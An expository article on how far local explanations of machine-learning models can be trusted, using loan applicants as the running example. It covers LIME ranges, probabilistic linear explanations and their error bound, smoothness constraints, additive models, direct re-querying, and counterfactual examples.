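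Ranges can also save computing time. On a dataset of home-equity loan applicants, Dhurandhar and colleagues reused each LIME explanation for other applicants within its range. This took less than a fifth of the queries needed to run LIME separately for each applicant.

In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) include the error in the explanation. They turn each feature into a yes-or-no condition and give non-zero weights to at most k conditions. In their example, an applicant is offered an interest rate of 8%. A low debt-to-income ratio subtracts 3 points and a short credit history adds 11.

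The contributions have to add up to the model's actual output, which LIME doesn't ensure. At the third lender, the model gives 50% at the applicant's income, but the line fitted to incomes within $20,000 gives 36.9% there and 42.1% at $50,000. A user who compared 42.1% with the model's 50% would expect the raise to hurt, even though the line's slope implies that it would help. Forcing the line through 50% removes the contradiction, but the slope stays at 0.52 and the predicted gain is still wrong.

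The method by Koriche and colleagues lets the user choose how local the explanation should be through a number σ. The program generates variations on the applicant in which each condition flips with a probability of e^(−σ)/(1 + e^(−σ)), or about 12% when σ is 2. The fidelity error measures how badly the weights predict the model's output over all these variations. The relevance error covers only the variations for which the weights give the same total as for the applicant, and measures how far the model's outputs for them differ from the applicant's. Koriche and colleagues prove that

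relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error

This is because all k chosen conditions stay unchanged in a fraction 1/(1 + e^(−σ))^k of the variations, and the weights give the same total in each of those variations. The average error within a group of at least that size can be at most (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the average error over all the variations. With two conditions, this multiplier is 1.29 when σ is 2 and 4 when σ is 0.

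In their experiments, Koriche and colleagues consistently got lower relevance errors than LIME. But a low relevance error mainly means that the applicant's other details matter little. It doesn't show what would happen if one of the chosen conditions changed. The conditions can also be too coarse. If the only income condition is whether the applicant earns at least $65,000, the explanation implies that going from $40,000 to $50,000 has no effect.

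A curved stand-in could follow the third lender's peak, which no straight line can. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) takes this approach and measures the error at 50,000 sampled points within a stated radius. A curve is harder to describe in a sentence than a slope, but reporting the radius and the error would be useful with a straight line too.

Researchers have mature tools for certifying predictions, but certification of explanations "barely exists", according to *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026). Certifying that an explanation is stable doesn't make it useful. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies individual pixels in saliency maps. The certified pixels from plain gradients located the right object hardly better than chance, although removing them sharply reduced the network's confidence.

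### Changing the model

Developers can also train the model to suit the explanation. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* proves that a known bound on the model's curvature makes the gradient informative. Limiting only the slopes does not make the gradient informative, but it does help people who query the model or look at contrasting examples, because it prevents the output from changing much between nearby inputs.

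The loss in accuracy depends on how smooth the developer requires the model to be. Lee and colleagues enlarged a digit classifier's linear regions without losing accuracy, but Srinivas and colleagues found that a strong gradient penalty sharply reduced accuracy. A moderate penalty therefore seems worth trying. However, the digit classifier's linear regions were still tiny after training, so a bank would have to measure its trained model's curvature before promising an applicant anything.

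Another option is a model that people can read directly. An additive model computes a separate function of each feature and adds the results. The bank can print the function for income as a curve, and an applicant can compare two points on it to see how any raise would change the score. The curve can have any shape, including the third lender's peak, so a readable model doesn't have to be linear.

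Models of this kind can also include terms for groups of features. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) shows how to calculate guaranteed explanations for them. Each explanation is a set of features that, when held fixed, guarantees that the prediction won't change as long as the other features stay within a given range. On a heart-disease dataset, these sets contained an average of 29% of the features when the others could move only slightly, and 61% when the others could take any value in the range of the training data. A guarantee that covers realistic changes can therefore need many more features than one that covers only small changes, even for a readable model.

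Replacing a network with a linear copy can reduce predictive accuracy. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained linear models to imitate neural networks on several regression datasets and measured how much of the variation in each network's outputs the copy reproduced. Some copies matched their networks closely but lost the networks' accuracy advantage over simpler models. In several cases, the copy predicted the real outcomes less accurately than a linear model trained directly on the data.

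This can happen because a network's advantage may lie in a small part of its output. If a copy misses 5% of the variation in a network's predictions, that 5% may be everything the network learned beyond a straight line. A bank that wants a linear model should therefore train one on repayment records instead of copying its network.

### Running the model again

The most direct way to find out what a raise would do is to increase the income and rerun the model. The table compares the result with the slopes' predictions, in percentage points.

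| Source of the answer | First lender, $10,000 more | Third lender, $5,000 more | Third lender, $10,000 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | +25.0 | +10.0 | +20.0 |
| Line fitted within $10,000 | +23.8 | +6.4 | +12.7 |
| Line fitted within $20,000 | +21.1 | +2.6 | +5.2 |
| Direct query | +23.1 | +10.0 | −3.3 |

At the first lender, any of these answers would be good enough for the applicant. At the third, the gradient is exactly right for a $5,000 raise but badly wrong for a $10,000 raise. The fitted lines spread the error across both raises, so they underestimate the benefit of the smaller one and still predict the wrong direction for the effect of the larger one.

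Each query gives the effect of only one raise. To cover every raise up to $10,000, the bank could run the model at steps of $1,000, which takes ten queries because the applicant already has the output for their current income. Every income in the range is then within $500 of a tested one. The third lender's output never changes by more than 2.7 points per thousand dollars, so the bank can predict the effect of any raise in the range to within about 1.3 points.

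Finding out whether a model reacts to several features at once takes many more queries. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many for a model whose slopes can't exceed a limit L. Suppose p features can each increase by up to δ, and the output rises by at least ε somewhere in that range. Because the slopes are limited, the output must also be higher at every point close enough to that place. If the user tries n random points and reports a reaction whenever the output rises, the probability of detecting it is

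sensitivity = 1 − (1 − (2ε/(Lδ))^p)ⁿ

The specificity is 1, because a model that doesn't react never gives a false alarm.

The paper's example is a watermark that covers ten pixels. The user wants to know whether changing those pixels by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. With L = 1, the paper reports a sensitivity of over 90% for roughly 20,000 evaluations, but its formula gives 88% for 20,000 and reaches 90% at about 22,000. For a single pixel, five evaluations give 92%.

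The formula underestimates the number of evaluations needed if the model reacts only near the edge of the range. For example, if the output rises only when all ten pixels are close to their upper limit, the region that a random query has to hit is 1,024 times smaller, and 90% sensitivity takes about 22 million evaluations. An evenly spaced grid avoids this problem. In this example, three values per pixel are close enough together that the grid cannot miss a reaction, so detection is certain with 3 evaluations for one pixel and 3¹⁰, or 59,049, for ten.

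The number of queries still grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together, which rules out this method for whole images. This matters much less for loan applicants, who usually ask about one or two changes. All these guarantees also depend on knowing a limit on the model's slope, since without one a narrow spike could lie between any two tested points.

Direct queries have to be realistic to be useful. If a raise also increases the applicant's tax, the bank has to change both entries before it reruns the model.

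### Showing a contrasting example

A bank can also show the applicant a similar case with a different outcome. If the whole case is realistic, related features change together rather than separately. Such examples clearly helped the students in the CLUE study, but people may wrongly assume that other cases near the example have the same outcome.

Suppose the third lender approves loans at a probability of 55% or more. It refuses our applicant, who is at 50%, and says it would have approved the loan at an income of $45,000. That is true, but this lender approves only incomes between $42,500 and about $46,900. An applicant who took $45,000 as a minimum and reapplied with an income of $50,000 would be refused again.

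The nearest example with a different outcome is an income of $42,500. If the lender guarantees that it is the nearest, the applicant also learns that no smaller raise would be enough. Günther and colleagues point out that most programs can't guarantee this, because they search by rules of thumb and stop at a reasonably close example. Even if the example is the nearest, the applicant gets no warning about $50,000.

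Even without the guarantee, an example is informative about nearby inputs if the model is simple enough. Günther and colleagues illustrate this with two models that give the same example. In a shallow decision tree, the inputs around the example get the same classification as the example, but in a random forest, which combines many trees, the classification changes a tiny distance away.

They also prove that an example becomes informative if the user knows a limit on the model's slopes and sees the example's score as well as its classification. At $45,000, the third lender's output is 60%, 5 points above the cut-off. Since the output changes by at most 2.7 points per thousand dollars, it must stay above the cut-off for incomes within about $1,900 of that, or between about $43,100 and $46,900. The applicant could count on approval in that range, and would know to ask again before relying on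 a raise beyond it.
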